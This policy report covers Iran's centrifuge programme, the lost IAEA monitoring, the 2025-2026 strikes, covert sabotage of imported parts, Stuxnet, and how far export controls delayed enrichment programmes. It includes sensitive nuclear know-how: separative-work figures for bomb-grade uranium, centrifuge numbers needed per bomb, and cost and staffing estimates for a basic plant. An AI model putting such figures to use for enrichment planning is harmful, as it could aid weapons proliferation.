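Inspectors continued to visit Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, so they knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed there but not how many it had made. The IAEA says it cannot restore its knowledge of the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. Inspectors could count whatever Iran showed them in new inspections, but without production records they could trust, they could not establish that Iran had shown them everything.

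Even a fairly small number of missing centrifuges can matter. Almost 52 months passed between the end of component monitoring and the Israeli attack of 13 June 2025. In that time, Iran could have accumulated the 1,000 to 1,250 IR-2m centrifuges needed to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb a year by setting aside about 20 to 25 a month.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium makes the problem worse. The IAEA estimates that on the day of the attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the standard formula for separative work, producing 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium, enough for one bomb, takes about 56 SWU from this material if the waste still holds 20 per cent, compared with about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium. A single cascade of 164 IR-2m centrifuges could do the 56 SWU in about a month. Inspectors could once treat a few hundred missing rotors as a minor discrepancy,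 but with this uranium also unaccounted for, that many rotors could equip a plant able to produce enough material for a bomb.

### What the strikes destroyed

Just before Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades in three plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, with more than 20,000 centrifuges in all. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and it ended on 24 June. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the attacks had extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz, and it expected very significant damage at Fordow.

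The attackers also struck the factories that made centrifuge parts. According to the IAEA, they destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center, where Iran made and tested rotors for its advanced machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (September 2025) concluded that the strikes had disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges and destroyed Iran's ability to make more.

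The first part of that judgement is easier to support than the second. Inspectors had counted the installed machines within weeks of the attack, and the damage to the halls was visible from above. The last count for manufacturing was more than four years old. Nobody outside Iran could be sure that the known workshops were the only ones, or that all the machine tools were still in them. Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA on the first day of the war that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials.

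The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their targets included the Karaj site, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). The Institute complains that the IAEA has not published its observations of the known centrifuge factories. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency can provide no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, or on whether Iran has stopped making, assembling and testing them. Six earlier Security Council resolutions, which Western governments regard as back in force since September 2025, require Iran to suspend all such work.

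### What the IAEA knows in late 2026

The IAEA's latest quarterly report, circulated to governments on 13 November 2026, did not fill these gaps. Since the war of June 2025, the only nuclear facility the agency has inspected in Iran is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and has no centrifuges. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening Iranian nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

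| What inspectors used to check | Last verified | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor, bellows and centrifuge production | February 2021 | Stocks and current output unknown |
| Centrifuges in the three operating plants | 27 May to 11 June 2025 | Plants badly damaged, number of surviving machines unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | May and June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
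| Fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Never | Exact location and contents unknown |

The IAEA is most worried about the Isfahan plant. Iran announced it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored highly enriched uranium, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and status were still unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran wrote in its original letter that it "intends to establish" the plant, so it may have contained no centrifuges when the war began. With a current inventory of rotors, the agency could at least have estimated how many centrifuges were available to install.

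Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) reported in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into a fortified tunnel complex near Natanz in the autumn of 2025. If the strikes had disabled nearly all the installed machines, any centrifuges moved there must have been salvaged from the damaged plants or taken from uninstalled stock. The IAEA cannot test either explanation, because it has had no access to the tunnels and stopped tracking centrifuge production in 2021.

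*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found more road activity at the mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time, along with strengthened tunnel entrances. But the analysts said they could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim, since lorries carrying centrifuges look much like lorries carrying other cargo.

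At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany protested that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The agency has been unable to track Iran's centrifuge rotors and bellows for almost six years. The United States has offered a reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

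## Sabotage of centrifuge components

Export controls and sanctions affect whom a state buys from as well as what it can buy. A factory that orders a vacuum pump openly can deal with the manufacturer, ask for test results and return a faulty unit. A secret centrifuge programme often has to buy through traders and front companies, and may not know who handled a part on the way. Intelligence services have reportedly exploited this to supply parts that fail. In *U.S. Working To Sabotage Iran Nuke Program*, a 2007 CBS News report by MacVicar, Velie and Guttman, former State Department official Mark Fitzpatrick said that agents can make small changes to components Iran buys on the black market because the buyer doesn't know exactly who the seller is.

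An altered part can do more damage than a refused licence. After a refusal, the buyer knows to look elsewhere, but a buyer who unknowingly receives an altered part installs it among good machines and may lose some of them. Once the buyer discovers the fault, they also have reason to suspect every other part from an unfamiliar supplier.

The evidence for these operations varies widely. Iranian officials have described several of them, but they have reason to blame foreign agents for their own failures. One case went through an American court. Much of the remaining evidence comes from anonymous officials and a few named participants and analysts.

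### The Tinner family and the CIA

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum equipment, worked with A. Q. Khan for about three decades. In the late 1990s his sons Urs and Marco joined him in supplying Libya. *In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (Broad and Sanger, 2008), a New York Times investigation, reports that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later persuaded his father and brother to spy as well. Officials told the reporters that the agency paid the family as much as $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase full of cash.

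There is good evidence that the Tinners were informants. Gary Samore, who ran the White House's non-proliferation office when the operation began, said on the record that the operation gave the United States its first indications that Iran had acquired centrifuges. The evidence that the Tinners were saboteurs is weaker, because Broad and Sanger relied on American and European officials who would not give their names.

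Urs Tinner himself said on Swiss television in January 2009 that he had sabotaged equipment for enrichment plants so that it would malfunction on first use (Lewis 2009, *Tinner Talks*). He did not say which country the equipment was for. A named participant is usually a better source than an anonymous official, but Tinner was under criminal investigation and had much to gain from presenting himself as an American agent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* warns that people have often exaggerated the family's role in breaking up Khan's network, frequently with the Tinners' encouragement.

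The Swiss government destroyed documents that might have settled the matter. In May 2008 Switzerland's president, Pascal Couchepin, confirmed that the government had shredded files seized from the Tinner family, including designs for centrifuges and nuclear weapons. He said the aim was to keep them from terrorists. American officials told Broad and Sanger that the US government had urged Switzerland to destroy the files, mainly to hide the CIA's dealings with the Tinners.

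### Pumps from an American laboratory

In 2003 and 2004, IAEA inspectors found identical vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya. The pumps looked sound but did not work properly. According to Broad and Sanger, investigators traced them from the German manufacturer, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A European official who had studied the case said that experts there had made sure the pumps would not work.

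There is better evidence for the pumps' route than for their purpose. The German magazine Focus reported in 2005 that seven Pfeiffer pumps sold to American national laboratories in 2000 had ended up in Iran and Libya. A senior official close to the IAEA told the Institute for Science and International Security that one of them had reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. David Albright, the Institute's head, said in 2011 that equipment found at Iran's nuclear sites had passed through an American laboratory, which had apparently modified it.

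KUNC's *Inside The United States' Secret Sabotage Of Iran*, the radio report that quoted Albright, suggested that the equipment might have been bugged to reveal the location of secret nuclear sites rather than sabotaged. A pump bugged this way would be extremely useful for finding a hidden centrifuge plant. There is no public evidence that any pump revealed a site's location, and Natanz was already public by the time inspectors found the one pump known to have reached it.

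Some later accounts linked the pumps to the Tinner family. An article in The New Republic combined Albright's remarks about the family with the New York Times's reporting on the pumps. The Institute for Science and International Security replied that it did not know whether the Tinners had helped deliver the pumps, and that the claim needed closer scrutiny. The family's expertise in vacuum equipment makes a connection plausible but is not evidence of one.

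### Fifty centrifuges in 2006

In the next case, Iran had installed power supplies from Turkey at its pilot plant at Natanz. Khan's network did business with two makers of industrial control equipment in Turkey. The power supplies failed early in 2006, and about 50 centrifuges broke apart. MacVicar and colleagues date the failure to April, the month Iran tested its first full cascade of 164 machines.

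Fifty centrifuges would have filled nearly a third of that cascade. At the IR-1's usual output of 0.8 SWU a year each, they would have contributed only 40 SWU a year, less than 1% of what a bomb requires. The loss mattered mainly because Iran had few working machines and was still learning to run them together.

Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said in January 2007 that someone had "manipulated" the equipment. An official statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing, but it does not establish who was responsible. Foreign officials who attributed the failure to sabotage would not let CBS News identify even their countries. Fitzpatrick cautioned that Iran might blame foreign agents for faults caused by its own haste. Aghazadeh may well have preferred to blame sabotage rather than incompetence, but it was also embarrassing to admit that foreign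 agents had got into his organisation's supply chain.

Aghazadeh said Iran responded by checking all its imported instruments. If so, Iran lost much more time to the sabotage than it took to replace 50 machines, but it also learned to inspect its purchases.

### Stuxnet and the converters at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked equipment Iran had already installed. It took over the controllers for the frequency converters, which set the speed of the centrifuge motors. The attack did not require anyone to sell Iran an altered part, but the worm's makers evidently knew a good deal about what Iran had bought.

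The American security company Symantec found that Stuxnet acted only on systems with frequency converters from at least one of two manufacturers, one in Finland and the other in Tehran, and only when the converters were running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, name the manufacturers as Vacon and Fararo Paya. They doubt that Fararo Paya made its converters from scratch and think it more likely bought major pieces abroad, where export controls on them were looser.

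That range includes the IR-1's normal frequency of about 1,064 Hz and the roughly 1,000 Hz at which Iran often ran the machine to reduce breakages. Symantec's researchers were not experts in industrial control, but they noticed that the United States restricted exports of converters above 600 Hz because of their use in enrichment. This restriction, meant to deny converters to states like Iran, helped the researchers work out what the worm was for.

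Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge motors for short periods over several months and suppressed the warnings that would have alerted the operators. The highest speed it commanded would have given an IR-1 rotor a wall speed of 443 metres per second, about the most its aluminium can withstand. It is less clear whether the rotors ever reached that speed, or whether separate safety systems protected some of them.

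No government has publicly described what Stuxnet did at Natanz, so estimates of the damage depend on the IAEA's quarterly counts of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about six cascades, or more than a tenth of the 8,692 machines then installed. The problems were concentrated in one section of 18 cascades.

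| IAEA report | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

The number of cascades operating in this section of the plant had halved before Iran disconnected any of them, so something was already wrong by the summer of 2009. Six cascades were still out of use in August 2010.

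IR-1s break often even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 870 machines in a plant of this size. Losing 1,000 in a few months was therefore well above the normal rate. Albright and colleagues considered whether a badly made batch could explain the losses, but could not see why it would have run for so long before failing. They also could not confirm that the plant used either make of converter. Later writers are often more confident than they were. Although the title of their paper is a question, the Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, credits them with an estimate that the worm destroyed at least 1,000 centrifuges.

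Iranian leaders contradicted each other. Ali Akbar Salehi, who then ran the Atomic Energy Organization, said in November 2010 that Iran had discovered a computer virus before it did any harm. Within days President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". His statement is an official admission of damage, but it does not help establish how much.

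The dispute over lost enrichment is harder to resolve. Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose in the quarter when the centrifuges broke and stayed at the higher level. Albright and colleagues point out that production was still far below what the machines were designed to achieve, and that Iran was using more uranium for each kilogram of product. They think the worm failed if it was meant to destroy the whole plant, but may have set Iran back for a while if it was meant to do limited damage.

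In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the worm may have helped Iran on balance. Datamation reports her view that it exposed weaknesses at Natanz that Iran would otherwise have missed, while the rest of the world relaxed because it thought the programme had suffered a setback. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. That growth rules out a lasting halt, but it doesn't show how much Iran would have produced without the worm.

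The direct loss was probably small on either view. If 1,000 IR-1s had stood idle for a year, Iran would have lost 800 SWU, about a sixth of the work needed to enrich uranium for one bomb. Any larger loss would have to come from the surviving machines running badly or from operators slowing down while they looked for the cause. Iran stopped enriching for a few days in November 2010, and Albright told KUNC that this simple step had thwarted the further attacks built into the worm.

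Iran's irregular buying may have protected it from the worm. It had acquired converters from several countries, including Germany and Turkey, and had changed suppliers several times. The oldest section at Natanz showed no obvious widespread damage. One explanation is that this section had too few converters of the two targeted makes to trigger the worm, but Albright and colleagues could not test this.

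### The substituted aluminium

*Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2013), a sworn statement by an American customs investigator, describes the best-documented case, which began as a routine licence application. In September 2007, a buyer based partly in Iran ordered 1,800 feet of aluminium tubing from a company in Illinois, for delivery to the United Arab Emirates. The tubing was made of 7075 alloy, with a diameter of 105 mm and a strength of 572 MPa, both well above the dual-use list's thresholds.

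The buyer said oil companies would use the tubing to carry low-pressure steam, an odd use for an aerospace alloy. An American official visited the customer's address and found only an Iranian trading company. In February 2008 the Commerce Department refused the licence.

By then the Illinois company was cooperating with investigators, and an undercover agent later took over its correspondence. The buyer arranged for Nicholas Kaiga, a businessman in Brussels, to receive the tubing and forward it to Malaysia. Kaiga certified that it would stay in Belgium for use in helicopter parts. In autumn 2011 the investigators replaced the tubing with a weaker alloy, 6061, that needed no licence for export to Malaysia, and let the shipment go. In October 2012 the buyer complained that he had received the wrong metal and sent photographs from an internet address in Iran.

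The court record supplies these facts but not the investigators' motive for the switch. *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a New York Times article written during the 2015 nuclear talks, treats the switch as part of the sabotage campaign and says the tubes would have shredded if Iran had installed them. King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* (2014) describes it as a way to build a prosecution without giving up controlled goods.

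The claim that the tubes would have failed is reasonable. A rotor made of 7075 aluminium of the strength ordered would burst at about 450 metres per second, according to the formula for thin-walled rotors. The substitute alloy typically has a strength of at most about 310 MPa, so it would burst at about 340 m/s. An IR-1 is designed to run at 334 m/s, which leaves almost no margin for flaws in the metal.

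The details of the case fit a prosecution better than sabotage. The buyer had ordered 15-foot tubes, but the substitutes were 12 feet long, and a saboteur who wanted Iran to install them would surely have got the length right. The undercover agent also kept recording conversations with Kaiga after the buyer discovered the switch. Kaiga pleaded guilty and in 2015 received a 27-month sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Newly Unsealed Federal Indictment Charges Iranian Businessman*. The Iranian buyer, whom the department charged in 2016, was still a fugitive when a court unsealed the indictment in 2022, and no court has tried the allegations against him. Investigators could have wanted a conviction and also welcomed any damage the tubes did.

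The 1,800 feet of tubing was a modest quantity. An IR-1 rotor is about 1.8 metres long, so the tubing would make about 300 rotors before any waste, not quite enough for two cascades. Withholding it may not have kept even that many rotors from Iran, because in December 2010, almost a year before the switch, the buyer told the agent that his customer had just obtained the same item from another company.

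### Explosions at Natanz and Zarif's platform

In July 2020 an explosion at Natanz destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened plant where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. A spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization acknowledged that the explosion could slow the development of those centrifuges. American newspapers reported that Israel had planted a bomb. If so, this was an attack on a factory, and there is no sign that the bomb arrived inside a purchased part. Arsonists reportedly burned another of the organization's workshops that summer, though it is not clear that this workshop made centrifuge parts. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *Memo on Reported Destruction of Secret Workshop in 2020*, trace the report to Iranian documents that a hacking group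 had released. Iran blamed the fire on Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

A second explosion at Natanz, on 11 April 2021, cut the main and emergency power to an underground enrichment hall. Centrifuges need to slow down gradually, and a sudden loss of power can leave them vibrating until they break.

Accounts conflict on how the explosives got in. Alireza Zakani, who headed the Iranian parliament's research centre, said someone had hidden 300 pounds of explosives in equipment that Iran had sent abroad for repair. In an Israeli television interview that June, Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of Mossad, hinted that Israel was responsible but did not claim it. Euronews (2021) reported that the interviewer, Ilana Dayan, said in a voiceover that the man responsible had supplied the marble foundation on which the centrifuges stood, with the explosives inside. If either story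 is true, Iran brought the explosives in itself, hidden in its own equipment. An unnamed intelligence official told the New York Times only that somebody had smuggled in a device and set it off remotely.

Estimates of the damage differ almost as widely. Zakani spoke of thousands of centrifuges destroyed, while Salehi said that only IR-1s had been damaged. Press reports put the setback at nine months. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA official, told Zero Day that Iran could recover in about six months if it abandoned the damaged cascades and installed 1,500 of the more powerful IR-2m machines in an empty part of the hall. This would restore its previous capacity with a quarter as many centrifuges.

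Iran's political response probably mattered more than the repairs. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent and presented this as a reply to the attack. Inspectors can no longer account for the stock it then built up. Iran also wanted leverage in the talks under way in Vienna, so it might eventually have taken this step without the sabotage, but the attack gave it an occasion to do so.

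The most recent disclosure about a sabotaged component came in January 2025, when Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice-president and formerly foreign minister, told an Iranian interviewer that the Atomic Energy Organization had bought a centrifuge platform with explosives inside it. The Associated Press report, which ABC News published as *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*, calls this the first clear Iranian acknowledgement of how far Mossad had penetrated the programme and links it to the April 2021 explosion.

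A fuller translation in Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025) makes that connection doubtful, because Zarif adds that Iranian experts detected the explosives. He gave no date, though in the version carried by the Russian news agency TASS, the organisation bought the platform "recently". If the Iranians found the explosives in time, Zarif cannot have been describing a platform that blew up in 2021, although Israel might have supplied several and Iran might have found only some. His statement is good evidence that Iran believed it had bought at least one rigged platform, but it doesn't confirm Dayan's account of the 2021 attack.

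Zarif was talking mainly about sanctions, which he said forced Iran to buy through several intermediaries instead of ordering from a factory. Israel needed to infiltrate only one of these intermediaries, he said. As a supporter of negotiations with the West, he had a political reason to stress this effect, but Fitzpatrick had described the same weakness from the American side eighteen years earlier. In 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Uncovers Rigged Device in Nuclear Program, Similar to Pager Attack*, Iranian state television made a similar allegation about the missile programme, saying that a foreign supplier had provided faulty parts that could have made missiles explode before launch.

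### Time lost and lessons learned

The main benefit of sabotage is probably the time a programme's engineers spend checking parts that nobody has touched. Suppose each centrifuge uses one part of a certain kind, and 1 per cent of those parts are faulty. The chance that a cascade of 164 machines contains no faulty part is $0.99^{164}$, or about 19 per cent. Engineers who know this have to test every part or accept that most of their cascades will contain a faulty one. Diplomats told MacVicar and colleagues that making Iran believe in tampering could delay it as effectively as real tampering. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, also described fear inside the programme as one of the benefits.

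The high failure rate of the IR-1 makes these effects hard to measure. If 10 per cent fail each year, a cascade loses about 16 machines to ordinary breakage. A few more failures would not prove sabotage to the operators, who might miss it or waste months looking for it. Outsiders who count broken centrifuges have the same difficulty. Ian Stewart of King's College London told the New York Times that sabotage had "clearly slowed things down", but no one in the article put a figure on the delay.

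Inspecting every component for sabotage also catches ordinary defects, which can make enrichment plants more reliable. By 2014 Iran was confident enough to display what it had found. King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014) describes an exhibition of imported equipment, including pressure sensors and centrifuge parts, that the Atomic Energy Organization said foreign agents had tampered with. The display suggested that Iran's inspections were working, at least some of the time, but it also gave foreign analysts new information about what Iran was buying and how.

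Distrust of imports is also a reason to make parts at home, where foreign agents can't alter them in transit from abroad. It is difficult to say how much sabotage contributed to Iran's decision to do this, because export controls and sanctions also gave it reasons to, and it had begun making centrifuges before the power supplies failed in 2006. Iran also kept buying foreign pressure gauges and carbon fibre, presumably because it would rather risk tampering than rely on its own lower-quality versions.

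Some sabotage operations also require a government to let through trade that it might have stopped. While the Tinners were informing for the CIA, they still supplied Khan with precision manufacturing equipment and helped run the factory in Malaysia that made parts for Libya. In the aluminium case, the investigators withheld the controlled tubing but allowed two earlier orders of steel, about eight tonnes in all, to go through Belgium to the buyer's company in Malaysia. The steel needed a licence only if it was going to an embargoed country such as Iran, and the investigators had reason to think the buyer was in Iran.

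An altered part carries a similar risk. If the buyer finds and repairs the fault, the saboteur has supplied a working pump or power supply that an export control might have kept out. The switch to a weak aluminium alloy avoided this problem because the buyer could not turn it into a strong one.

Secrecy can also make it harder to prosecute smugglers. A former American official defended the effort to shield the Tinners by asking what message a trial would send to future informants. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that the clumsy American intervention had backfired by creating far more publicity, alerting Iran to the sabotaged equipment and weakening the chance of a legal precedent in a country that had often neglected its export controls. The Institute would have preferred that the Tinners plead guilty in return for light sentences.

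Sabotage would also have conflicted with the procurement channel in the 2015 nuclear deal. If agents had tampered with goods that Iran bought through the channel, Iran would have had good reason to go back to smugglers, whose shipments the IAEA could not check. Shortly before the deal, a senior official told the New York Times that the covert campaign would probably continue even if the talks succeeded.

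## How long the controls delayed enrichment programmes

Nobody can observe a delay directly. Anyone who says that export controls delayed Pakistan's programme by two years is comparing what Pakistan did with what it would have done if foreign firms had sold it everything it asked for. Analysts have to estimate what a country would have done from its own plans or from the experience of other countries. Plans are usually optimistic. Iraq hoped to have 500 centrifuges running by 1996, but even without the 1991 war it might have missed that date for reasons unrelated to export controls. Other countries are an uncertain guide too, because they had different engineers, budgets and designs.

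### Why a blocked part may cost no time

Suppose a state needs four things before it can start its first cascade and works on all four at once. The figures are invented.

| Task | Months needed | Slack, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Rotors | 36 | 0 |
| Building and pipework | 28 | 8 |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 24 | 12 |
| Frequency converters | 12 | 24 |

The cascade starts in month 36, when the rotors are ready. Slack is how far a task can slip without holding up the start. If a supplier government blocks the converters and the state needs another 15 months to replace them, they arrive in month 27 and the cascade still starts on time. If replacing them takes another 30 months, they arrive in month 42 and the cascade starts six months late. In general, when a replacement takes $r$ extra months and the task has $s$ months of slack,

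$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\; r - s)$$

Delays from different parts also cannot simply be added together. Suppose supplier governments also block the rotors, which then take 12 months longer. The cascade cannot start before month 48, so the late converters, which arrive in month 42, cause no further delay. Blocking the rotors alone would have delayed the start by 12 months and blocking the converters alone by six, but blocking both delays it by only 12. A government can therefore stop many shipments and cause only a modest delay.

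All this assumes that different people work on each task. In a country with few good engineers, a blocked converter may take people away from the rotors and slow the whole programme, even though the converters had plenty of slack in the schedule.

The length of a delay also depends on the state's goal. By Habib's figures, 1,000 P-2 centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year. If controls limit a plant to 500, it may open on schedule but take a year longer to produce that amount.

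### The 1981 estimate for Pakistan

American officials exploited Pakistan's shortage of engineers. Williamson, writing in August 1981 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), gave three aims for the demarches of the previous three years: to take advantage of Pakistan's weakness in science, management and especially engineering, to keep it from drawing easily on the industry of more advanced countries, and to make it manufacture items it would rather have bought to specification. ACDA hoped the extra manufacturing would divert managers and technicians from other work, but none of the three aims was to stop the programme altogether.

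Some 300 demarches in three years works out at about two a week. Most went to Western Europe and the rest to Japan, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and other parts of Asia. They covered much more than centrifuges, and Williamson's account of the results is uneven enough to be fairly believable:

- The enrichment programme, the subject of more demarches than any other, lost about two years.
- Work on extracting plutonium probably lost less, though the delay was harder to assess.
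- A lack of zircaloy, a zirconium alloy that encases reactor fuel, brought the manufacture of unsafeguarded fuel almost to a halt.
- The controls did not seriously impede the plant that made uranium hexafluoride.

Zirconium was a promising target for export controls. Norway rejected Pakistan's requests for equipment to manufacture it, and West Germany agreed not to export zirconium tubes. The supply of nuclear-grade calcium metal was even more concentrated. Its only Western European source was the French firm Minemet, which the French government could watch closely. Frequency converters, by contrast, had possible suppliers in many countries.

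The two-year figure comes from officials who were judging their own work. The intelligence committee had asked the State Department's intelligence bureau to write the report, but ACDA took over on the grounds that it had initiated nearly all the demarches. Its staff knew the campaign better than anyone else, but they also had an interest in concluding that it had worked. Williamson did not explain how they arrived at two years or which milestone was delayed. The Wilson Center repeats the figure as ACDA's assertion.

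Pakistan first enriched uranium at Kahuta in April 1978, about seven months before the first American demarche, so the campaign cannot have delayed that step. Any delay came later, as Pakistan expanded from a few machines to a full plant. A delay at that stage is plausible, since the French stopped 9,000 bellows in 1979 and the Swiss seized rotors in 1981. By about 1983 Pakistan could reportedly enrich enough uranium for one bomb every two years, according to Kemp's chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski. If ACDA was right, Pakistan might have reached that point in about 1981 without the campaign.

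Kemp gives a different reason for Pakistan's slow progress. The drawings that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands described an advanced centrifuge that was hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistan's engineers had to compromise so much that their version lost the advantages of the original. Kemp thinks they would probably have got further by starting with a simpler machine of their own.

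Kemp's and ACDA's explanations can both be true. A difficult design requires better materials and more precise parts, and a state that cannot make them has to order them abroad, where governments can stop the sale. The demarches may well have delayed Pakistan by two years, but they could do so partly because Khan had committed it to a centrifuge it could not build alone.

### What American planners expected

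In 1960 the American government began trying to estimate how long a country would take to build a hidden centrifuge plant. Union Carbide, which ran the government's enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, studied the question that year, sorting countries by industrial level. It revised its estimates in 1964, after building centrifuges of its own. The National Security Archive gives both sets of estimates, in years.

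| Industrial level | Examples from 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American know-how | 1964, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Low | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with outside help | Not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The difference between the last two columns is an official estimate of how long secrecy would delay a programme. Withholding American know-how would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. The study expected that whether the least industrial countries could build a plant at all would depend on outside help.

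The revised *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) describes what each group of countries would have to import. An industrial country would need no imports. An intermediate one would probably buy some of the hardware and auxiliary equipment. A country with little industry would have to buy finished centrifuges and nearly everything else, and would need foreign technical advisers to help build and run the plant. Export controls would therefore matter most against the countries that were already least able to build a plant.

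The smaller plant in Levin and colleagues' study was to make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. They estimated that it would cost about $43.5 million to build and $4.5 million a year to run with one of the six centrifuge models they considered, which they thought would be a heavy burden for a country with little industry. But they expected more advanced models to cut the costs by as much as three-quarters. They recommended that the United States and its allies keep centrifuge research secret and control exports of advanced machines and critical components.

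The two studies were right about some of the difficulties. In 1960 the authors had seen no sign that anyone had run even two centrifuges connected together, and they expected a country to spend much of its time on cascades. Iran later spent years on that problem. The studies also predicted that a country might shorten the work with foreign technology, as Pakistan did.

The estimates have a mixed record as forecasts. Pakistan took about eight years to go from its first known approach to a supplier in 1975 to a modest weapons capacity around 1983, which is within the study's range for a country with foreign technology. Iran received its first drawings in 1987 and tested its first full cascade 19 years later, more than twice the longest time in the table. The 1960s studies assumed a well-organised state determined to build a bomb, and barely covered the many states that would be neither well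 organised nor determined.

### Kemp's case

Kemp argues that the barrier these studies described has largely disappeared. He focuses on the simple Soviet type of centrifuge that Gernot Zippe reproduced in Virginia. The US government published Zippe's reports before it decided to keep such work secret. In the two decades after 1960, Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started centrifuge programmes, and most relied on those reports.

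Accounts of Kemp's findings give different totals. His article and his chapter in the Sokolski volume refer to 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Of these, 17 began with small, simple machines, and 14 of the 17 developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, refers to 21 programmes, as does Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The totals may differ because one country had two programmes, though neither account says so. Nextgov also describes the 14 as countries that used minimal technical and human resources, which is not quite the same as working without foreign help.

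In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British ambassador Peter Jenkins counts only 13 unaided countries. The missing country could be a borderline case such as Britain, which received American centrifuge technology in 1960, but that is a guess.

Kemp measures the time from a programme's start until its basic centrifuge was ready for mass production. For the programmes with known dates, the average is 25 months, plus or minus 11 months. The British and American teams that started in 1960 each had no more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. Australia, the slowest, never had more than six people on its team and took almost six years to get a cascade working. The 11-month margin therefore seems to be the uncertainty in the average, and an individual programme can fall well outside it.

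The state would next have to produce the centrifuges. Kemp estimates that it would need about 5,000 basic machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Making 20 a day, 15 to 30 workers could finish them in a year. The British hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make the parts for their pilot plant. On these figures, a state could have a plant's worth of centrifuges about three years after starting.

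The cost would be modest too. In 1959 the German firm Degussa offered a basic centrifuge for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money, so 5,000 of them would cost around $9 million. The 1964 estimate of $43.5 million is more than $300 million in 2012 money. Much of the difference is because Levin and colleagues costed a plant with twice the output and included its building, its pipework and the facilities for making the feed gas and finished metal. Kemp's figure covers only the centrifuges, and he acknowledges that the rest of the plant might cost more than they do.

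His most important claim is that a basic centrifuge needs few of the specialised materials and tools that governments control, and that most states could make the rest themselves or find substitutes. If so, even perfect enforcement would barely delay a state that chose this machine. This is a much more serious objection than the usual complaint that smugglers get round the rules, because better policing would not answer it.

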